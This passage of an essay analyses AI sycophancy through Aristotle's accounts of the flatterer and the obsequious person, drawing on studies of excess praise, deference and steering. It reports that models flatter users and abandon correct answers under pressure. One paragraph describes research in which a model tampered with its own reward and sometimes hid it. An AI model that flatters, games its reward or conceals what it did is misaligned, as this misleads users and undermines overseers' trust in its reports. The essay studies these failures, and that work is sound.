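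Meng also warns that a less sycophantic assistant might seem less empathetic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, found some support for this. They asked 877 people to read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. Chatbots rated as more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic. The ratings fell into three related groups, which the researchers called uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers liked excitement, disliked obsequiousness and had mixed reactions to uncritical agreement. An assistant could therefore probably stop flattering people without seeming cold. In the first of these studies, where the users were talking about stress, the chatbots disagreed so rarely that the researchers had to exclude the questions about disagreement from their analysis.

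### Who gets praised, and for what

Approving of what someone did is different from praising him. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured praise separately, by comparing the amount a model gave with the amount the user deserved. They estimated the quality of each contribution (V) and what one would expect from a person of that kind (E), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The praise someone deserves rises with V − E, up to a limit, and the excess is

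excess praise = praise given − praise deserved, or zero if this is negative

This is close to Aristotle's "mean relative to us". "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but is too much for an engineer who has solved the same sum.

By this measure Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 12.0% of its replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 32.3%. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Claude's was 1.3% on economics questions with a correct answer and 41.9% on moral reasoning. It found "a poetic, contemplative quality" in the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance". These models praise too much mainly where there is no answer key. Asking for an opinion made this worse. When the user added "What do you think?", GPT-5.4's rate rose from 7.1% to 15.2%. A surveyor who shows an assistant his novel and asks whether to leave his job is asking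 for an opinion on a question with no answer key.

The study also offers evidence on whether assistants treat different people alike. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted the conversations into ten groups by how much praise the user deserved. In GPT-5.4's conversations, users in the highest group deserved nearly 200 times as much praise as those in the lowest, but the model gave them only about four times as much. On questions with correct answers, Claude adjusted somewhat to the person, praising the least able users in about 68% of replies and the most able in about 51%. In moral and other interpretive conversations, the models hardly adjusted.

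GPT-5.4 gave much less praise in the highest group than the formula allowed. The researchers were looking only for excess, so they don't count this as a fault, but Aristotle would. Someone who responds to a shallow remark and a brilliant one with similar warmth overrates the first and may be unfair to the second.

How much praise a person deserves is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers fitted their formula to their own judgements. Two experienced schoolteachers who judged the same kind of replies agreed only moderately with each other and somewhat less with the researchers, so the exact rates of excessive praise could change with different judges. The finding that praise varies little with ability is more reliable because it depends mainly on counting how often the models praised people.

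### Agreement and praise come apart

Praising everything and opposing nothing seem to be separate habits in language models. A model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models problems they could already solve, such as 18 − 12, from a user who believed the answer was 5. They averaged the internal numbers over cases where a model agreed with a false claim, and subtracted the average over cases where it didn't. The result is a direction inside the model that corresponds to false agreement. They found directions for praise and for correct agreement in the same way.

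The researchers then added a multiple of one direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered. Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims but left praise and correct agreement nearly unchanged. Adding the direction for praise increased praise and changed little else. The direction for praise was almost at right angles to the other two throughout the model. The directions for false and correct agreement were nearly identical in the early layers and separated later, although both kinds of agreement produce the same words, "Yes, you're right."

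Stopping a model from endorsing false claims may therefore not stop it from flattering users. If a test only checks whether an assistant accepts users' false claims, an assistant that corrects a user's arithmetic but calls him brilliant would still pass.

### What developers ask for

Developers' guidelines treat sycophancy as a fault. OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. It explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had designed the assistant to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values, and that each of these qualities could have unintended side effects. It promised to change the model's training and standing instructions, and to strengthen honesty and transparency, which are principles in its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave. Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear "rather than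 what is true and helpful", and says that Claude should respond with empathy when people seek emotional support from it.

Both companies want an assistant to be pleasant, but not at the expense of truth or the user's good. Aristotle asks nearly the same of the friendly person, except that the companies also mention honesty in their guidelines.

It is harder for an AI assistant than for a dinner guest to judge how to treat someone. Aristotle's friendly person can see whether he is talking to an old friend or a nervous stranger, while an assistant may have only one typed sentence to go on. OpenAI observed that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all.

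### Models that stop listening

Aristotle advises correcting a fault by pulling towards the opposite extreme, as people straighten a bent stick, but the correction can go too far. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found that making four small open models less sycophantic could also make them worse at revising their answers in light of evidence. After a model had answered a question, the researchers either suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure, or gave it a reference note with relevant evidence. A good assistant should resist the suggestion and use the evidence in the note.

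Before any correction, the models often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely suggested a wrong one. Llama-3.2-3B did so in 74% of cases on average, though Qwen3-8B did so in only 17%. An unsigned note led the models to correct their mistakes in 54% to 64% of cases. All four corrected fewer when the user presented the same information as his own opinion. This doesn't fit an assistant that simply defers to its user, since such an assistant would be swayed more by the user's opinion than by an unsigned note.

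Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave way less often after this training, by 33 percentage points, but it also corrected its mistakes in response to evidence less often, by about 50 points. This made it somewhat like the quarrelsome man on the village hall committee, whose answer doesn't depend on what anyone says to him.

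The damage was common but didn't always occur. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B both less likely to give way under pressure and better at using evidence. Training a model on both goals together usually helped but didn't remove the problem. Qwen3-8B had rarely given way before, but training it to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four sets of questions.

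A model's behaviour may also depend on how much room it has to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models can't finish their reasoning, giving way to a user and correcting a real mistake behave like results of a single tendency to change the answer, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the models could reason at length, the two were no longer linked in this way, and users' objections led the models to correct mistakes more often than to give way. A test that cuts replies short may therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it is, and may encourage developers to train away a useful willingness to reconsider.

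Quarrelsomeness involves indifference to giving pain as well as obstinacy about facts. The closest evidence of such indifference in a widely used assistant comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June. Anthropic trained this model to follow the values in its constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. In the company's tests, the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which Anthropic defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising towards the user.

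## Is such an assistant obsequious, a flatterer, or neither?

A wine merchant who wants an order and a neighbour who wants to be pleasant may praise a bad poem in the same words. Aristotle would call the merchant a flatterer and the neighbour obsequious because their aims differ. So we can't classify an assistant just by counting how often it agrees with people or praises them. We also have to ask whether its agreement has an aim and, if so, what that aim is.

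*The Flatterer in the Machine* (2025), a podcast essay on Aristotle and AI, treats the assistant as a flatterer that works for reward. Other writers describe something closer to the obsequious person, who pleases people with no further aim. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that the assistant can't be either, because a language model has no motives.

### Is reward a kind of gain?

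The essay's main argument is that "the flatterer seeks social advantage; the model seeks high reward scores". It calls this parallel structural, not metaphorical.

The merchant has the order in mind while he praises the poem, and he has the money afterwards. The parallel holds only if the model gets its reward as the merchant gets his order, and it isn't obvious that it does. The reward is a score used to adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, whether or not the model wants a high score, or wants anything. The model can't save or spend its rewards. In an ordinary conversation there is usually no reward, though the company may use a customer's ratings to train a later version.

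Even if a model did want approval, approval is not money in Aristotle's sense. In V.5 he describes money as a kind of guarantee that we can get what we need later, and a model can't exchange a high score for anything. His broader definition in II.7, where the flatterer is after his own advantage, could apply to a model. Suppose a model were agreeable in training so that its developers would release it without changing it further. It would be pleasing them for an ulterior end, and we could reasonably call it a flatterer if staying unchanged were an advantage to it.

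Developers do look for hidden aims. According to *Governing AI through character*, Anthropic's public account of this work opens with *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter their father because they understand his test. Anthropic warns that AI systems may similarly show evaluators what the evaluators want to see.

The same article describes Anthropic's research on reward tampering, in which a model interferes with the calculation of its own reward. The researchers trained a model on tasks that progressed from political sycophancy to more serious kinds of cheating. They then counted 45 cases of tampering in 32,768 trials, and in seven of them the model also tried to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempts in 100,000 trials. This is some evidence that a model can learn to pursue reward. But tampering was rare even after training in cheating, and the result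 doesn't show that ordinary assistants praise people to get reward.

*The Flatterer in the Machine* later concedes that the flatterer's motive is missing, since an AI has no personal gain to seek, and it leaves open whether the model is a *kolax* or an *areskos*. It then argues that flattery depends on the corruption of a relationship and not on the flatterer's inner state. In IV.6, however, Aristotle distinguishes the obsequious person from the flatterer only by what they want. The paper's account would also count people who are simply mistaken as flatterers. The shipowner's former clerk isn't flattering anyone if he sincerely thinks the poems are masterpieces, even though his advice to print five hundred copies is as bad as the merchant's.

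### Selection by approval and aiming at approval

Training selected the model's behaviour by approval, but it does not follow that the model now aims at approval. If growers save seed from the sweetest strawberries each year, their strawberries will become sweeter without aiming at sweetness.

People selected for the same result can also have different aims. Suppose a theatre rehires the actors who get the most applause. After ten seasons the whole company will be good at getting it. Some will be playing for applause, while others will be absorbed in their parts and hardly notice the audience. The manager can't use his applause records to tell which actors are which.

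Accounts of training often treat what training selected for as what the model aims at. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a model learns to "exploit" the reward model's sensitivity to agreement. The word suggests that the model has noticed a weakness and is taking advantage of it. From the training method, we know only that adjustments which increased agreement also tended to increase the score, so training kept them. *The Flatterer in the Machine* similarly explains the model's behaviour by its incentives. When Aristotle says that the obsequious person pleases people "not because of anything else", he means what the person wants, not how he came to be like that. The shipowner's neighbour may have learned to praise people as a child because her father gave her sweets for it, even though she no longer expects any.

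Approval may not fully explain how the behaviour arose. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which agreement earns no reward. A company wants its assistant to look reliable, and users don't know how reliable it is. If they check surprising answers more often than expected ones, an answer close to their own view is less likely to expose a mistake. When the company advertises high enough precision, this alone makes it worthwhile to shade answers towards users' existing views. If users checked every answer equally often, the assistant would exaggerate instead, because bold answers are typical of a very reliable source. The model finds the best strategy under certain assumptions and isn't based on observing real assistants, but it shows that we can't conclude an assistant was rewarded for agreeing just because it agrees.

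### Obsequious or complacent?

Rehani and colleagues quote Cotra's 2021 description of sycophants as people who want to do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" regardless of the long-term consequences. This is close to Aristotle's obsequious person, who considers only the immediate pain he would cause. Cotra also includes people who satisfy the letter of their instructions, which Aristotle doesn't mention. Calling the assistant obsequious avoids the difficulty about reward, because a person can be obsequious without gaining anything. The term also fits a model that calls two years of lying to a girlfriend "unconventional".

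The obsequious person does, however, aim to be pleasant, and he believes he ought not to cause pain. Germani and Spitale deny that a model has either. They define a sycophant as someone who acts obsequiously towards an important person to gain an advantage, and say models have "no interests, no concept of advantage, and no social goals". They trace "sycophant" to the Greek *sykophantes*, literally someone who shows figs, which meant a malicious informer. (Aristotle's own word for a flatterer is *kolax*.) The meaning later shifted from accuser to deceiver to flatterer, but they point out that the word always referred to a person acting for a purpose.

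They would rather call models "complacent", meaning that models tend not to question what a user tells them. They derive the word from the Latin for "to please greatly", by way of the French *complaisance*. It is therefore closely related to "Over-Complaisant", Chase's old name for Aristotle's obsequious person, who differs from the models in that he is trying to please.

Their argument is better at showing that a model isn't a flatterer than that it isn't obsequious. If a model has no interests, it can't seek its own gain, as a flatterer does. But to show that it isn't obsequious either, they need the stronger claim that it has no aims of any kind. Their reason is that models only generate text shaped by optimisation and statistical patterns. Yet a thing with a mechanism can still have aims in a modest sense. We can predict a chess program's moves by saying that it is trying to protect its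 queen, because if we block the obvious way to do so, it will find another. In the same sense, a model would aim at pleasing people if it changed its answers when they stopped pleasing anyone. Experiments can test this without deciding whether the model has feelings or is conscious.

Germani and Spitale separate the model from its developers, who can have motives. A company may use a complacent model to flatter its customers, in which case the company is the flatterer. Well-meaning developers may also produce a complacent model by accident if they train it on short-term satisfaction.

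Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, likewise contrast deliberate human flattery with a tendency that emerges from a model's training and design. They also describe differences in conduct. Human flatterers know who has power over them and adjust their praise accordingly. Skilled ones steer a conversation towards a compliment, as Theophrastus's Flatterer does when he tells his patron what people are saying in the Stoa. An assistant usually waits for the user to express an opinion and then agrees with it. This is only weak evidence that it is less like the Flatterer, because an assistant rarely gets to start a conversation. Aristotle's obsequious person also mostly responds to what others say and do.

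### What each character would do

If a person's aim is hidden, we can change the circumstances and see what he does. The same change should produce different reactions in the merchant, the neighbour and a third guest who agrees because he believes almost everything people tell him.

| Change in the circumstances | Flatterer | Obsequious person | Credulous person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person will never learn the answer | stops agreeing, unless it still pays | has no reason to agree | goes on agreeing |
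| The other person has little power or standing | agrees less | agrees as much as before | agrees as much, unless standing is a sign of knowledge |
| An expert contradicts the other person | sides with whoever can reward him | tries to please both, or sides with the person present | sides with the expert |
| The other person objects but gives no reason | gives way if it pays | gives way | has little reason to give way |

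A credulous guest can easily look obsequious, because he too agrees with nearly everything. But credulity isn't a fault of friendliness, and Aristotle doesn't discuss the credulous person in IV.6.

### When the user can't see the answer

An assistant goes on agreeing with people after its training has ended, when no reward follows. This makes it look more like the obsequious neighbour, who would still agree with the shipowner after he lost his money, than the flattering merchant, who would probably stop. But the assistant might keep agreeing from habit, as the merchant might, or because nothing in the conversation distinguishes it from a training conversation.

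Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether it matters who will see the answer. They gave two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They then added a sentence in which the user endorsed the wrong answer that another model had picked as the most plausible. In one condition, they told the model that the user would see its answer and might reply. In the other, they told it that only an independent grader would see the answer and that the user could never learn it. The models moved towards the user's wrong answer by a similar amount in both conditions.

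This result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions about who would see the answer. The researchers therefore asked them who would see it, and gave them a separate choice between two options, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. The models understood who would see the answer and used that information when it affected their score.

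The result counts against likening the assistant to either of Aristotle's characters. If the neighbour or the merchant were marking the shipowner's poem anonymously for a competition, neither would have a reason to give it a high mark, because the shipowner would never know and so couldn't be pleased. Only someone who took the shipowner's opinion as evidence that the poem was good would still mark it up.

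The experiment has limits. In both conditions the researchers told the models that only factual correctness affected their score, so the comparison tests the effect of an audience, not of a reward. The models might have agreed more if the user's approval had also affected the score. They may also not have acted as if the instructions were true, or agreement may be a habit that continues after it stops serving its purpose. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they could not offer compliments or comfort.

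Another way to separate obsequiousness from credulity is to test how models respond when users object without adding any content. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) measured how often such objections made three small models give up answers they demonstrably knew. Gemma-2-9B did so in 0.8% of cases and Mistral-7B in 10.7%, the lowest rate for each model in any condition. An obsequious person would find even an unexplained objection hard to bear, so these two models don't behave much like him. Llama-3.1-8B does, since it gave way in 38.6% of cases, slightly more often than when the user stated a wrong opinion (32.8%).

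The effect of a user's tone is harder to interpret. Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said in a report carried by Sentinel Colorado that models are more sycophantic when users are more emphatic. The report also mentions a working paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a chatbot was less likely to be sycophantic if it first turned the user's statement into a question. An obsequious person would give way to an emphatic speaker because contradiction would hurt the speaker more, while a credulous person would give way because the speaker sounded sure. Khashabi says the cause is hard to know.

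### Does it matter who is speaking?

Aristotle's flatterer chooses people who have something to give, while his obsequious person tries not to hurt anyone he meets. If assistants agreed equally with everyone, they would look more obsequious than flattering. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced student of the subject changed the rate little, by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model.

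*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) objects that these descriptions conveyed skill but no real social rank. Anyone can claim to be advanced, and the claimed expertise didn't always match the question. When the researchers used recognised roles that suited the subject and put the opinion in the third person ("A Board-Certified Physician thinks..."), deference did rise with authority.

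This is a fair criticism of the earlier study, but it doesn't show that the model is a flatterer. A physician's opinion on a medical question is good evidence as well as a sign of rank, so a credulous person would follow it too. Researchers could separate evidence from rank by using someone whose rank is irrelevant to the question, such as a hotel owner with a theory about kidneys. A flatterer would agree with him if he were rich enough, but a person who cared about evidence would not.

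Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also varied who endorsed the wrong answer. Experts, textbooks and the results of a lookup tool swayed the models far more often than the user did. The models followed a source more often as its accuracy, stated in the prompt, rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. When a professor and the user endorsed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answers sided with the professor more often than with the user. An obsequious person would have found this awkward, because it meant disagreeing with the person he was talking to. But the user had more influence than a friend or stranger whose opinion he was passing on. That may be slight special deference to the user, though people also tend to give more weight to what someone tells them directly than to hearsay.

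The models differed greatly. In a comparison where half of the suggested answers were right, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 21%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 98% and 27%. So Opus 5 was less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to accept an answer from a textbook. If the models differed only in their tendency to please the user, we would not expect them to differ so much in how they treated textbooks.

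Some influences on a model's deference don't fit any of these characters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) moved an authority's wrong claim from the beginning of a prompt to the end without rewording it. Deference rose in all five models, by up to 9.9 percentage points, although the move added no support for the claim and would not have made agreement more pleasing to anyone. The study also found that a base model, which had not yet gone through approval training, deferred readily when several authorities agreed. So we can explain some deference without assuming an aim or a history of approval.

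### Looking inside the model

If an assistant's conduct is ambiguous, its internal workings may help to classify it. Shapira and colleagues looked for the numbers, called weights, that supported deference in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 512 examples in which each model had given way to a user's unsupported claim. From billions of weights, they chose 1,000 whose removal should make such replies less likely, excluding those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then set the chosen weights to zero.

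The models gave way to users less often, even on questions and under kinds of pressure that weren't in the examples. They did about as well as before on reading, factual recall and programming. But they also deferred less to experts, textbooks and tools, including when these would have corrected a mistake. The researchers then repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, with no user's opinion in them. About a third of the weights they found were the same as before, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original search with fresh examples. The two kinds of deference therefore depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

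If the models agreed with users only to please them, removing the weights behind this agreement should not have made the models ignore textbooks. The finding therefore supports the view that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure to weigh evidence properly. It does not clearly extend to other kinds of sycophancy, because the researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights contribute to excessive praise of people's work or validation of their feelings and moral views.

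*When the market asks no price* describes work by Shiromani and colleagues on a "hypocrisy gap", in which a model internally represents the correct answer but agrees with the user anyway. Such a model may resemble the neighbour, who knows that the poem is bad, or it may resemble a patient who remembers what an encyclopedia says about his rash but accepts his doctor's different opinion. To show that the model is insincere, researchers would have to show that it still favours the correct answer after taking the user's opinion into account. Even that would not establish its aim, because the merchant and the neighbour are both insincere but have different aims.

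The same article reports that models trained to reason at length sometimes argue for a user's wrong suggestion in their written reasoning before replying. They may have accepted the suggestion and be looking for support, or they may have already decided to agree and be making up a justification. People who have talked themselves into something often can't say which of these they did.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found internal directions for agreement and praise, but these don't settle the question either. Strengthening the praise direction makes a model praise people more, but doesn't show what the praise is for. It would be more useful to find an internal representation of how pleased the user is likely to be, or of how highly a rater would score the reply. Researchers could then raise or lower it and see whether the model's agreement changed. None of these studies isolates such a representation.

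### Is it everybody's inferior?

The descriptions in the *Eudemian Ethics* may suit an assistant better than those in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, because we can apply them without knowing what someone wants. The Eudemian flatterer goes along with his companions in everything, and the obsequious person is "inferior to everybody".

The *Magna Moralia* is even easier to apply, because it describes the flatterer simply as someone who says more than is proper and true. Researchers define excess praise in almost the same way, and by this standard some assistants flatter people fairly often.

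Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, come close to the Eudemian idea of inferiority. They argue that a sycophant can't be a real friend in Aristotle's sense, partly because he tells you only what you would like to hear and so "doesn't put himself on an equal footing". This fits an assistant that drops a correct answer when a user shows displeasure. But an assistant's ordinary obedience isn't a sign of inferiority. It takes instructions because that is its job, as an apprentice electrician does, and it has no obvious free time of its own to give up.

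*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested deference more directly, by pairing models and describing one as having higher status. When the two were equally capable, the lower-status model deferred more, with an effect size of 0.30, about the gap between deferring 50% and 65% of the time. Differences in capability had a much larger effect. A weaker model deferred about 78% of the time whether the researchers gave it low or equal status. When they gave the weaker model high status and the stronger one low status, both deferred about 75% of the time.

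Models that defer this often, especially the stronger model when it defers to the weaker one, resemble the man in the *Eudemian Ethics* who puts himself below everyone. But the experiment tested how models treat one another, and they may treat users differently.

Other evidence counts against "everybody" and "everything". Opus 5 adopted few suggestions from anyone. Models preferred a professor's wrong answer to the user's, so they don't rank everyone equally. The framing of a prompt can also greatly change how often a model agrees. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophantic agreement in 93% of cases with a casual framing, 5% with a neutral one and 2% with an expert one. A man who gave way to everyone in a café and to nobody in an office would not be inferior to everybody. We would also hesitate to say that he had one settled state of character, unless something about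 the two places explained the difference.

The answer therefore depends on the behaviour. When assistants accept a user's false statement of fact, the experiments suggest credulity more than either of Aristotle's vices. But if a surveyor only asks what an assistant thinks of his dull novel and it calls the novel wonderful, credulity can't easily explain the praise, because he has given it no opinion to believe. This conduct is closest to the obsequious person's, though the experiments don't show whether the model aims to please him. The evidence that an assistant is a flatterer in the sense of IV.6 is weakest, since the assistant would need both an aim beyond pleasing people and something like money to satisfy that aim.

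### What conduct alone can show

Many researchers now define sycophancy without mentioning motives. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* counts a reply as sycophantic if it affirms what the user believes, whether or not it is correct. The paper compares models' errors on the same questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user. This shows that the opinion caused some of the errors, but a credulous model and an obsequious one could produce the same result.

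Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that "sycophancy" still implies an intention to win approval, which the usual tests don't measure. They suggest more neutral terms, such as "agreeableness bias". *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a model can give excessive praise or validation without changing its underlying judgement. A reader can't tell from the reply whether the model would give a different verdict in another setting.

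Eisikovits and Turner also say that "sycophantic" describes an AI's patterns of behaviour and not its character traits, because AIs aren't aware of anything, at least so far. Yet they call sycophancy an "algorithmic vice" and think it does some of the same psychological harm as human flattery. One such harm is suspicion, since you never know whether an obliging person likes you or wants something. This applies less well to a chatbot if, as they believe, it can't like you or want anything. Their other worry, that you can't tell whether your ideas are as good as the chatbot says, doesn't depend on the chatbot having a motive.

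Eylon and Heyd say in a footnote that their point that flattery is poor evidence also applies to flatterers who don't know why they flatter. If an assistant praises good and bad novels alike, the surveyor can learn very little about his own novel from its praise, whatever the reason for it.

Motives do matter for predicting how an assistant will behave when circumstances change. If it agreed with the surveyor because it believed him, better evidence should correct it. If it agreed to please him, it might respond to that evidence only by looking for a kinder way to agree. The surveyor could show it the novel again in a new conversation, say that a stranger wrote it, and ask whether the stranger should resign from his job. A harsher verdict would suggest that the earlier praise depended on the surveyor's being the author. But he still wouldn't know whether the assistant had been sparing his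 feelings or had taken his pride in the book as a sign that it was good.
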